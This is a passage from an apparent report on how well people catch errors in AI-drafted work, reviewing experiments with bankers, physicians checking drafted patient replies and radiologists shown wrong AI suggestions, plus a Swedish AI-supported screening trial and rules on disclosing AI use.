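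If the AI was wrong about 30 times in 100, the bankers caught about 45% of its errors. But they also spoiled nearly a quarter of its correct recommendations, so the advice got no better overall. They were not rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations, since they departed from them in 30% of cases.

The bankers in the experiment committed to their own view before seeing the AI's, which protected them from automation bias in a way that a broker who opens a finished email is not. But they had little chance to be useful. They had the same seven facts as the AI and were advising a "typical customer" rather than a person with a file, so they could not contribute anything like the phone call about the retirement community. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether human review can catch unsuitable advice, but better evidence that a reviewer with no extra information may add nothing to accuracy.

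### How customers responded

The researchers then presented the advice to customers, recruiting 137 visitors to the two branches in October and November 2021. They later excluded seven who had given the same answer throughout. For each of ten loans, customers received €100 to invest or keep, and decided once without advice and once with it. At least one in ten participants would receive the real proceeds of one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups.

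| Group | Customers | Advice given | Source, as described to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 45 | The AI's | An AI |
| Banker and AI | 42 | The bankers' final advice | A banker who had worked with an AI and had the final say |
| Banker only | 43 | The bankers' final advice | A banker, with no mention of the AI |

The researchers took the bankers' most common final answer on each loan as the bankers' advice. It differed from the AI's recommendation on two of the ten loans. The bankers rightly backed a €30,000 renovation loan that the AI had rejected, and wrongly turned down a €5,000 one that it had approved; both borrowers repaid. So the AI's advice and the bankers' advice were each right on seven of the ten loans. On another loan, where the borrower defaulted, the AI rated the risk low. The bankers most often rated it high, but still most often recommended investing, as the AI had.

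Customers followed the advice more often when they believed a banker had been involved. Yang and colleagues estimated the increase at 15.5 percentage points over the AI-only group, after adjusting for differences between the loans, the advice and the customers. On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical ratings and recommendations, 79% of decisions matched the advice in the banker-and-AI group, compared with 68% in the AI-only group. The effect was larger, at 21 points, on loans that the adviser rated as riskier, and smaller and not statistically significant on safer loans. Whether customers knew that the banker had used an AI made no significant difference.

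The advice was usually right, so following it raised customers' payoffs. The researchers estimate the increase at 45%, but they calculated it on a logarithmic scale, which gives very heavy weight to loans that pay back nothing, so it does not mean that customers took home 45% more money.

The comparison was also flawed because both groups with a banker learned that the banker's pay gave no incentive to mislead them, while the AI-only group received no equivalent assurance about the AI. Yang and colleagues addressed this in a 2024 online experiment by giving all 87 participants identical advice and telling them that it was right about 70% of the time. Attributing the advice to a banker who had used AI still increased agreement, but by only seven points. These participants came from a different population, but seven points is probably closer to the effect of the banker's involvement alone.

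### Reassurance, or a false signal of checking

One interpretation of these results is that the banker helps customers act on good advice, which would make a human sign-off valuable even if the human changes nothing. People who feel uneasy about a machine's recommendation may ignore it even when the machine is usually right. In the online experiment, participants who were unsure of their own choices reported feeling more secure and comfortable about relying on the advice if a banker had taken part.

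The less comfortable interpretation is that customers take the banker's involvement as a sign that someone has checked the advice, so it would make them more likely to follow bad advice too. The field experiment comes close to showing this, because customers followed the advice more when bankers were involved, even though the bankers had not made it more accurate.

A banker's name on the advice can help or harm customers, depending on how good the advice is. Suppose that the name raises the share of advice customers follow from 68% to 79%, whether the advice is right or wrong. If 70 recommendations in 100 are right, customers follow about eight more right ones and three more wrong ones. If only 30 are right, they follow about three more right ones and eight more wrong ones. The researchers did not test poor advice on customers, but they warn that a human in the loop could lead people to rely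 too much on the advice.

Another experiment suggests that a chatbot can persuade people even when its advice is bad. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two fictional index funds, one of which was clearly better. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to the University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). A chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest.

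Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they were promoting, but significantly less than the chatbot did. That seems to conflict with the German result, where human involvement made advice more persuasive. The likely reason is that the savings bank's AI supplied only a rating and a recommendation, whereas the chatbot could present arguments. Brokers now send fluent arguments written by a language model under a trusted person's name, a combination that neither experiment tested. It would be surprising if this were less persuasive than either part alone.

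The second interpretation is the safer basis for supervision. It also matters for the client entering the retirement community, who knows about the $120,000 payment and could have caught the mistake without any training. A line such as "your adviser has reviewed this recommendation" encourages that client to stop checking. If the adviser read only the email, the firm has weakened the only check by someone who knew about the payment, without replacing it.

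### The human baseline

A reviewer who misses some unsuitable advice may still serve clients better than an adviser who works without AI, so a firm needs to know how good unaided advice is to judge review fairly. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a study that compared 190 professional advisers with nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each adviser and model recommended one of seven portfolios, from very safe to very risky, for each of the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

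According to *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025), an earlier version of the study, the advisers worked in international private banking in western Europe, had been giving advice for about 11 years on average and looked after 39 clients each. They answered the survey in late 2019 and early 2020, before language models were in common use. The survey described each fictional client's age, gender, income, wealth, investment experience and lifestyle.

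The human advisers' main fault was projection, a tendency to recommend what they would choose for themselves. An adviser who held 31 percentage points more in shares than the average adviser (one standard deviation) had real clients with about five points more in shares. That could partly reflect investors choosing like-minded advisers. The fictional clients rule out this explanation because every adviser advised the same ten. In that exercise, advisers whose own portfolios were one standard deviation riskier had 31% higher odds of recommending one of the two riskiest portfolios, and 49% higher odds of recommending the very riskiest. There was no clear effect for safer portfolios. With real clients, projection was weaker among older and more experienced advisers.

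Advice shaped by the adviser's own risk tolerance is a suitability problem, even when the adviser has all the facts about the client. The customer profile in Regulation Best Interest includes many factors, but the adviser's risk tolerance is not one of them.

The models had different faults from the humans. Most of them recommended similar, cautious portfolios and responded less to differences in clients' circumstances. But some newer models recommended more risk than the humans, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations. The models did not project an adviser's preferences onto clients once the researchers removed personal information about the adviser from the prompt.

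King's Business School estimates that £100,000 would grow over 20 years to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and £189,100 under the most cautious model's. The cautious portfolio would reduce long-term volatility only a little. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would cut the human figure to about £190,300, removing almost all of its advantage.

Those figures assume that the client either pays a fee for a human's advice or gets a model's advice for free. A client whose adviser signs whatever the model drafts could pay the fee and still get the worse advice. After the same 1% fee, the most cautious model's portfolio would be worth about £156,000, some £34,000 less than if the adviser had relied on their own judgement. A long-term investor could lose roughly this much if an adviser signs the draft without checking it, even if every statement in the recommendation is true.

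More growth over 20 years does not always mean better advice, because the cautious portfolio is the right one for a client who needs the money in 20 months. The study had no correct answer for each client, so it can be used to detect bias and unresponsiveness but not to measure how often either side was wrong. A model that matches the overall spread of human recommendations has not necessarily learned to give suitable advice. If advisers would put a young surgeon in portfolio 6 and a retired widower in portfolio 2, a model that swaps the two produces the same spread. The researchers therefore recommend testing models client by client instead of judging them by their averages.

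The King's researchers also favour a hybrid, in which AI writes the first draft and a qualified professional can challenge or override it. The idea is reasonable, since the draft might restrain an adviser's personal taste for risk and the adviser might notice circumstances that the model underweights. But their study did not test it, and when bankers in the German savings bank experiment made the final decision, their good and bad changes roughly cancelled out. A proper test would compare three sets of recommendations for the same clients: the adviser's alone, the tool's alone, and the adviser's after seeing the tool's draft. The King's study covers the first two, and the savings bank experiment compares the last two.

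Projection also makes overrides harder to interpret. An adviser who personally holds mostly shares may find a draft too cautious and move the client to a riskier portfolio. The firm's records would show this as a correction, even though the adviser had replaced the model's bias with their own. A supervisor could look for this by comparing advisers who have similar clients. If one adviser raises the risk in 40 out of 50 drafts and colleagues do so in about 15, the supervisor should examine that adviser's overrides as closely as the tool's drafts.

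## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

The clearest evidence on how many errors professionals catch in AI drafts comes from medicine. In a 2025 experiment, 20 doctors checked drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors, and let about two-thirds of those errors through. The doctors had to approve each reply before it went out. US brokerages may soon be free to drop this kind of check for many mass messages.

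### From the patient's message to the reply

Most US health systems let patients write to their doctors through a portal, which is a secure website or app linked to the patient's health record. AJMC (2026) reported that patients sent an average of 2.5 messages each in 2025, up from about one in 2020. Office visits rose by only 17% over the same period.

Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of health record software, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies in April 2023. When a patient's message arrives, the software sends it to a language model with selected information from the patient's record. The model's draft appears below the message in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can click "Start with Draft" and edit the text, or click "Start Blank Reply" and ignore it. The patient receives nothing until the clinician presses send, and the only person who checks the draft is the clinician,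 who also needs to clear the inbox.

The tool has spread far beyond its pilot, though the figures are patchy. In 2024, nearly 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using it, according to EMARKETER's *Physicians are using genAI to respond to their patients' MyChart messages*. The American Society of Nephrology's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care* described broad rollouts around the country by November 2025. At Washington University in St. Louis, all outpatient clinicians now have the tool, which writes thousands of drafts a month, according to WashU IT. Epic's *Real results right now* reports that more than 85% of the company's customers use its AI, but that figure covers every AI feature Epic sells.

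### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues ran the 2025 experiment and published it in npj Digital Medicine as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each physician reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, edited the replies as they saw fit and "sent" them. Fourteen drafts were sound. The other four contained seeded errors, known mistakes that someone plants in a review queue to measure the detection rate. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them:

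- One draft misspelled the name of a medication.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. In this condition, a lack of insulin makes acid build up in the blood, and without prompt treatment it can kill.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 physicians corrected all four. Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Afterwards, 90% of the group said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use.

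The child's ketoacidosis was the hardest problem to see, and only five physicians caught it. Advice about stomach viruses can be sound, so a physician who checked the draft line by line might have found nothing false in it. To catch the error, the physician had to return to the original message and work out the diagnosis independently, and the blood clot required the same effort. But at least 13 physicians also missed the wrong drug name, which appeared in the draft itself, so subtle omissions don't fully explain the missed errors.

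For each error, seven to nine physicians sent the draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would have missed the second group's failed reviews.

The simulation had only 20 participants, so 13 misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The physicians also lacked their usual access to the patient's full situation, and no real patient would suffer if they were careless. Fuller records might have exposed the wrong drug name, but they would probably have made less difference for the child, whose symptoms were textbook signs of ketoacidosis. A more serious gap is that no group of physicians wrote replies without AI, since a busy doctor might have given outdated vaccine advice unaided.

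### Edited replies that keep the draft's content

An earlier experiment did include unaided replies. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, by Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023), six cancer specialists each answered 26 messages from fictional patients, each accompanied by a summary of the patient's history. The specialists then each edited draft replies to another 26 messages, without knowing that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had written the drafts. The Lancet Digital Health later published a version of the study.

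The specialists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited drafts 160. The edited replies they sent were nearly five times as long as the ones they wrote themselves, and harder to read.

Chen and colleagues also compared the substance of the replies, sorting their content into ten categories. They found no significant overall difference between the drafts and the edited versions, but the unaided replies differed from both. Specialists writing unaided were more likely to tell the patient to come in, or to say what they would do themselves, such as order a test. The edited drafts contained more education and self-care advice. They also recommended urgent evaluation less often, although that difference was statistically significant in only one of the two sets of replies analysed.

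On a favourable reading, patients got explanations that a busy specialist would not have had time to write, and different specialists gave more consistent replies. Their agreement on what to include rose from 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But higher agreement can also result from doctors keeping the same omissions from the same draft. For a patient with an emergency, a missing instruction to come in matters far more than an extra paragraph of education.

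The specialists also rated what would happen if someone sent each draft unedited. They saw a potential for severe harm in 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%) and a potential for death in one more (0.6%). They edited the drafts they considered harmful more heavily. But the ratings include only the dangers they noticed, so a doctor who mistook the ketoacidosis draft for good advice would have rated it harmless.

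### Drafts in daily use

In practice, clinicians leave most of the drafts unused. Staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts, or 12% (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*). Computer logs of 75 health professionals in New York showed that use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model (Mandal and colleagues, 2025, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*). *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers two other trials, a 2023 pilot at Stanford and one in San Diego (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*).

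| Site | Scale | Drafts used | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 21,323 drafts | 12% | 20 of 43 clinicians said they replied faster |
| New York | more than 55,000 messages | 19% | Median of 331 seconds with a draft, 355 without |
| Stanford | 9,621 drafts | 20% | No change in reading or writing time |
| San Diego | 10,679 replies | – | Longer reading time, no change in reply time |

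Clinicians in New York saved 24 seconds per reply, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The saving may partly reflect their choices, since they could have used drafts mainly for easy messages. For every 100 drafts on screen, they used about 19 and saved roughly 460 seconds in total. Spending just six seconds looking at each of the other 81 would cancel that saving. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone. The software also drafted replies to every incoming message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

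Clinicians may still benefit from AI drafts that don't save them time. At Stanford, measures of workload and exhaustion fell even though the time spent on messages did not.

Clinicians usually edit the drafts they use. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, describe a near-universal need for edits in the live pilots. In a pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, according to Hu and colleagues. The Colorado clinicians were much less trusting than the physicians in Biro's simulation. Only 12 of 43 thought the tool posed a minimal risk of giving incorrect information, and five said it rarely needed significant edits.

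Low use gives patients crude protection, because a draft the doctor discards cannot put a wrong instruction into the reply. But it also means these pilots provide little evidence of how well doctors check the drafts they keep. The figures on use, editing and time do not measure how often doctors catch errors.

### What heavy editing measures

A clinician may edit a draft heavily because they are vigilant, because the draft is poor, or because they prefer to say something else. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) found evidence that such preferences matter a great deal.

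The researchers, from Dartmouth College, had 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinicians at a rural US hospital system. They set aside 144,000 for training and built their main tests from the rest. An automated judge compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently, and counted what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. The study did not observe any doctor editing a draft in practice, because the hospital did not use the models on live messages.

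Suppose a draft has ten sentences and the clinician's reply has four, two of which match sentences in the draft. The draft covers 50% of the reply, and 20% of the draft is usable. The researchers combined the two percentages into a single score using the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. In this example the score is 0.29.

The best models scored 0.25 and 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing. When they used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. A clinician would therefore have to edit a competent colleague's reply about as heavily as the best AI drafts. Much of the editing in live use probably reflects differences in style and judgement between doctors, so a hospital can't use the amount of editing to measure how carefully doctors check drafts.

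The method also assumes that clinicians keep editing until they have the reply they would have written themselves. The cancer specialists in the earlier experiment stopped long before that point. They removed nine words on average from drafts that needed drastic cuts by the Dartmouth measure.

The Dartmouth comparison better shows what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%, compared with 2% and 5% for models without special instructions. These models gave a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. The models tended to answer where a clinician would first have asked a question. An Ohio State analysis, *Use of a Medical Communication Framework*, also found that drafts often lacked necessary follow-up questions.

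Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes to her diet. The physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

A reviewer could shorten that draft, soften its tone and correct its grammar without thinking of the question, and the edits would still look diligent in the hospital's records. Changing the model is more promising. After the researchers trained models to cover the themes that clinicians consider important, 29% of the drafts asked about symptoms. This system-level supervision puts the question in front of the doctor without relying on the doctor to notice that it is missing.

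### What happens to checking as drafts improve

All seven live studies in the review by Hu and colleagues used GPT-4, a 2023 model. Drafts from newer models need much less editing. Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, tested two systems at the Mayo Clinic that used 2025 models and retrieved information from more of the patient's records. Six clinicians rated drafts for 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. They judged that no editing was needed in about 70% of their ratings for the two newer systems, compared with 28% for Epic's own drafts.

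The newer drafts improved more in completeness and empathy than in correctness. One wrongly recommended fasting before a blood test for prostate cancer. Another mentioned medication that was not in the patient's chart. In one case, all three systems recommended repeating the prostate test every six months, which was inappropriate for that patient. These examples come from clinicians' comments, and Cao and colleagues did not measure an error rate. They also point out that a draft needing little editing may still need just as much verification.

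The raters agreed much less about correctness than about empathy. Doctors seem to judge a draft's tone more consistently than its accuracy, which is a problem for any hospital that relies on their impression of the draft.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their experiment became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. If reviewers relax when 22% of drafts are faulty, they have even less reason to stay alert when only 2% are.

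Better drafts may also lead doctors to use more of them, which could let more errors reach patients. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, its doctors use 20% of the drafts, and one in five of those contains an error. If the doctors catch 60% of these 40 faulty drafts, 16 reach patients. Now suppose a better model puts errors in only one draft in 20, and the doctors use 80% of its drafts. They again handle 40 faulty drafts, but if they catch only 30% because most drafts look fine, 28 reach patients.

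Patients could still be better off in the second case, because doctors would also have made mistakes if they had written the 600 extra replies themselves. The live studies do not report how many mistakes doctors make in such replies. But the example shows why a hospital needs to measure the detection rate again each time the model improves, even if doctors report that the drafts are better than ever.

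Software could do part of the checking. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built a program that checks drafts for errors before the clinician sees them, using past replies to similar messages as a guide. They tested it on real drafts from Stanford's health system. A physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts, but the sample deliberately included a large share that the program had flagged, so the overall rate was probably lower. In a larger set of 1,570 drafts, the program flagged about 20%.

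The program found 59 of the 102 errors (58%) that the physician had identified in the smaller sample. It also reported 75 errors that the physician had not. With so many apparent false alarms, doctors might soon start ignoring its warnings, so it is not ready to replace their review. It does have one advantage over doctors, which is that its detection rate need not fall just because most drafts are sound.

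### When review removes the duty to mention AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must state in the message that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. The rule does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills. It also does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

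A doctor who sends a draft without reading it does not meet that condition. But the law sets no standard for how well the doctor must review the message or what share of errors the doctor must catch. A reply that the doctor skimmed and one that the doctor checked against the patient's record both qualify, and in either case the doctor has no duty to tell the patient that AI was used, even if the review removed no errors.

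There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. It encourages hospitals to keep a clinician involved, and a label saying that AI generated the message would mislead patients if the doctor had rewritten most of it. Patients might also stop noticing a warning that appeared on every message.

The Colorado clinics avoided the misleading label by adding the words "Automatically generated and then edited by", followed by the clinician's name, to every reply based on a draft. Patients could see that both AI and a human were involved, although the wording may overstate the human's part if the clinician changed nothing.

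A hospital has some incentive to leave out even that line. Hu and colleagues report that in a survey of 1,455 people by Cavalier and colleagues, respondents were slightly less satisfied with a reply when they learned that AI had been involved, although they still valued being told. Customers of the German savings bank were likewise more willing to follow advice when they believed a banker had taken part.

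But disclosure would also give patients a reason to question a reply that doesn't fit their symptoms. The physicians who sent the ketoacidosis draft unchanged would have qualified for California's exemption if they had read it. The child's parent would have received advice about a stomach bug under a doctor's name, and the law would not have required the message to mention AI or explain how to reach a human.

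## Experiments that show experts wrong AI advice

The 20 physicians who missed most of the planted errors in drafted replies were all doing one kind of task. Researchers have run similar tests on radiologists and on doctors making diagnoses, usually by deliberately making some of the AI's advice wrong. Experienced specialists and doctors who had taken a course on the weaknesses of AI both followed much of the wrong advice. In a very large Swedish trial, however, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, though they used it in a way quite unlike approving a finished draft.

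### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The screen also showed a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested.

No working AI produced the suggestions. The researchers made them correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

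| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average. When the AI suggested a wrong rating, they resisted it more than twice as often as the beginners, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

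The radiologists also departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply accepting whatever they were shown. The supposed AI was right in 28 of the 40 cases. At the rates in the table, a very experienced radiologist would correct five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions but change about five of the 28 right ones to wrong answers, ending with about as many right answers as the AI. An inexperienced radiologist would get about 25 right, three fewer than by accepting every suggestion. The German bankers who had the final say on loan advice showed much the same pattern.

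The table compares images that had right suggestions with images that had wrong ones, so it does not show how the radiologists would have done without AI. If the inexperienced group would have rated 60% of the images correctly by themselves, then 20 points of their 60-point drop would come from the help of right suggestions and 40 from the harm of wrong ones.

Experiments that include unaided readings confirm that wrong AI advice does some harm. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries on 20 scans, with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, Liu,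 Han and colleagues (2026) describe a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below its unaided level.

The mammography figures may not apply to ordinary work. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that the tool was simulated, that no patient's care depended on the readings, and that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. Sánchez therefore treats the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong AI advice, but not as an estimate of how much harm occurs in practice.

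The high error rate does exaggerate the number of mistakes that would reach patients, because a tool that errs once in 40 cases gives its users far fewer chances to be misled. It's less clear that the error rate exaggerates the share of wrong suggestions that people follow. A radiologist who notices several odd suggestions in one sitting has more reason to be suspicious than one using a nearly perfect tool. However, the use of a simulated tool may have led radiologists to follow a larger share of wrong suggestions, because 50 images gave them little chance to learn where it tends to fail, as they could by using a real product for months.

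AI can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test. But one would expect such a drop if people treat an unmarked image as cleared.

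The source of the advice may matter less than its form. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, physicians received the same incorrect advice labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. If a brokerage had junior staff write its drafts instead of software, its reviewers could have much the same difficulty.

### Physicians trained to distrust the model

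Training is an obvious remedy, and FINRA's proposal would require it for brokerages that stop approving some messages in advance. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with physicians who had already had AI training (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*).

All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and, if they wished, consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

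Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. They assessed the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

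These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the two groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was right only about 62% of the time in the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some of the second group probably never read the errors.

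The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. It does show that a doctor can complete a substantial course, be free to ignore the model, and still be misled by it. A firm that records only who attended its AI training therefore knows little about how well those people check drafts. It would learn more by giving them a few flawed drafts to check after the course.

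### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Half the cases in the physicians' trial and 30% of those in the main mammography test contained wrong advice. A good drafting tool makes far fewer mistakes, and research on visual search suggests that people are more likely to miss a mistake when mistakes are rare.

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

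The low-prevalence effect also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one hospital, researchers added 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. Players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

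Several things probably contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, blame drifting attention. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) puts more weight on haste. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "nothing there" and start to answer too quickly, but they miss far fewer targets if they can go back and correct themselves. If that applies to office work, it might be worth giving advisers a short time to recall an email after sending it.

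Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven other measures, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It mixed in bursts of frequent targets and told searchers how they had done, but it also produced more false alarms. Seeding errors in a review queue relies on a similar idea.

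Wolfe's original figures roughly illustrate how the rarity of errors affects review. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 drafts, half of which contain an error. At a 7% miss rate, the reviewer misses 35 of the 500 errors. With a much better tool, only ten drafts contain an error, and at a 30% miss rate the reviewer misses three. Clients are far safer in the second case, so the higher miss rate is no reason to prefer a worse tool. But the reviewer now reads 1,000 drafts to catch seven errors, which at four minutes a draft takes more than nine hours per error caught. That time is worth spending to catch advice that mistakes a child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug, but it is hard to justify when the error is a branch's opening hours.

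The percentages from suitcase X-ray searches don't apply directly to reviewing advice, because a searcher generally recognises a knife once they look at it, whereas a reviewer can read an unsuitable recommendation several times without realising what is wrong. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, nevertheless raises the same concern about clinicians who review the output of AI that seldom errs.

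### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence that experts can work well with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. Cancers are rare in screening, and radiologists read thousands of images a year. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. Standard screening detected 73.8% of cancers and AI-supported screening detected 80.5%. Both cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so AI-supported screening found more cancers without raising more false alarms.

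The researchers could estimate the number of missed cancers because they followed the women for two years. They counted a cancer as missed if doctors diagnosed it after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), screening found 338 of 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group.

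Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were found afterwards (82 against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed within two years. Some would have become dangerous later and others might never have, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis. Even so, radiologists did 44% less reading without missing more cancers, which is a very good result for a system that relies on human judgement.

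Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the radiologists worked:

1. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level.
2. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologist could see the score, but first read the images without any marks from the AI.
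4. If the score was 8 or higher, the radiologist then looked again with marks on the areas that the AI found suspicious.
5. The radiologist decided whether to call the woman back for more tests. For the riskiest 1%, the instructions were to do so unless the alarm was obviously false.

In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination and no AI was involved.

An adviser with a finished email can send the software's version to the client without doing anything else. The Swedish radiologists, by contrast, had no finished report to release, so they had to reach a decision about every woman. They also looked at the images before they saw any marks, although the risk score may already have influenced them.

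A mark is also easier to check than a conclusion. The radiologist can look at the marked area and judge whether it is suspicious. To check a diagnosis or an investment recommendation, a reviewer has to redo much of the reasoning behind it. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped in screening but not in a trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. The explanation is plausible, but Sánchez presents it as an untested hypothesis.

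The AI was also used to identify where a second radiologist would be most useful. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had risk scores in the top tenth. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found different results for other arrangements. Replacing one of the two human readers with AI left detection about the same, but the effect on the number of women called back ranged from a modest fall to a 90% rise.

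A brokerage could copy the Swedish arrangement. Software would score each outgoing email, send the riskiest tenth to two reviewers and highlight any sentence about charges. But it would be hard to tell whether the scores were accurate. The developers of the Swedish system used more than 200,000 examinations, with over 10,000 cancers marked based on biopsies. Few brokerages have thousands of emails with confirmed faults. They would also struggle to count the faults they missed, because a client who pays an undisclosed sales charge may never notice, whereas a patient with a missed cancer usually returns to a doctor.

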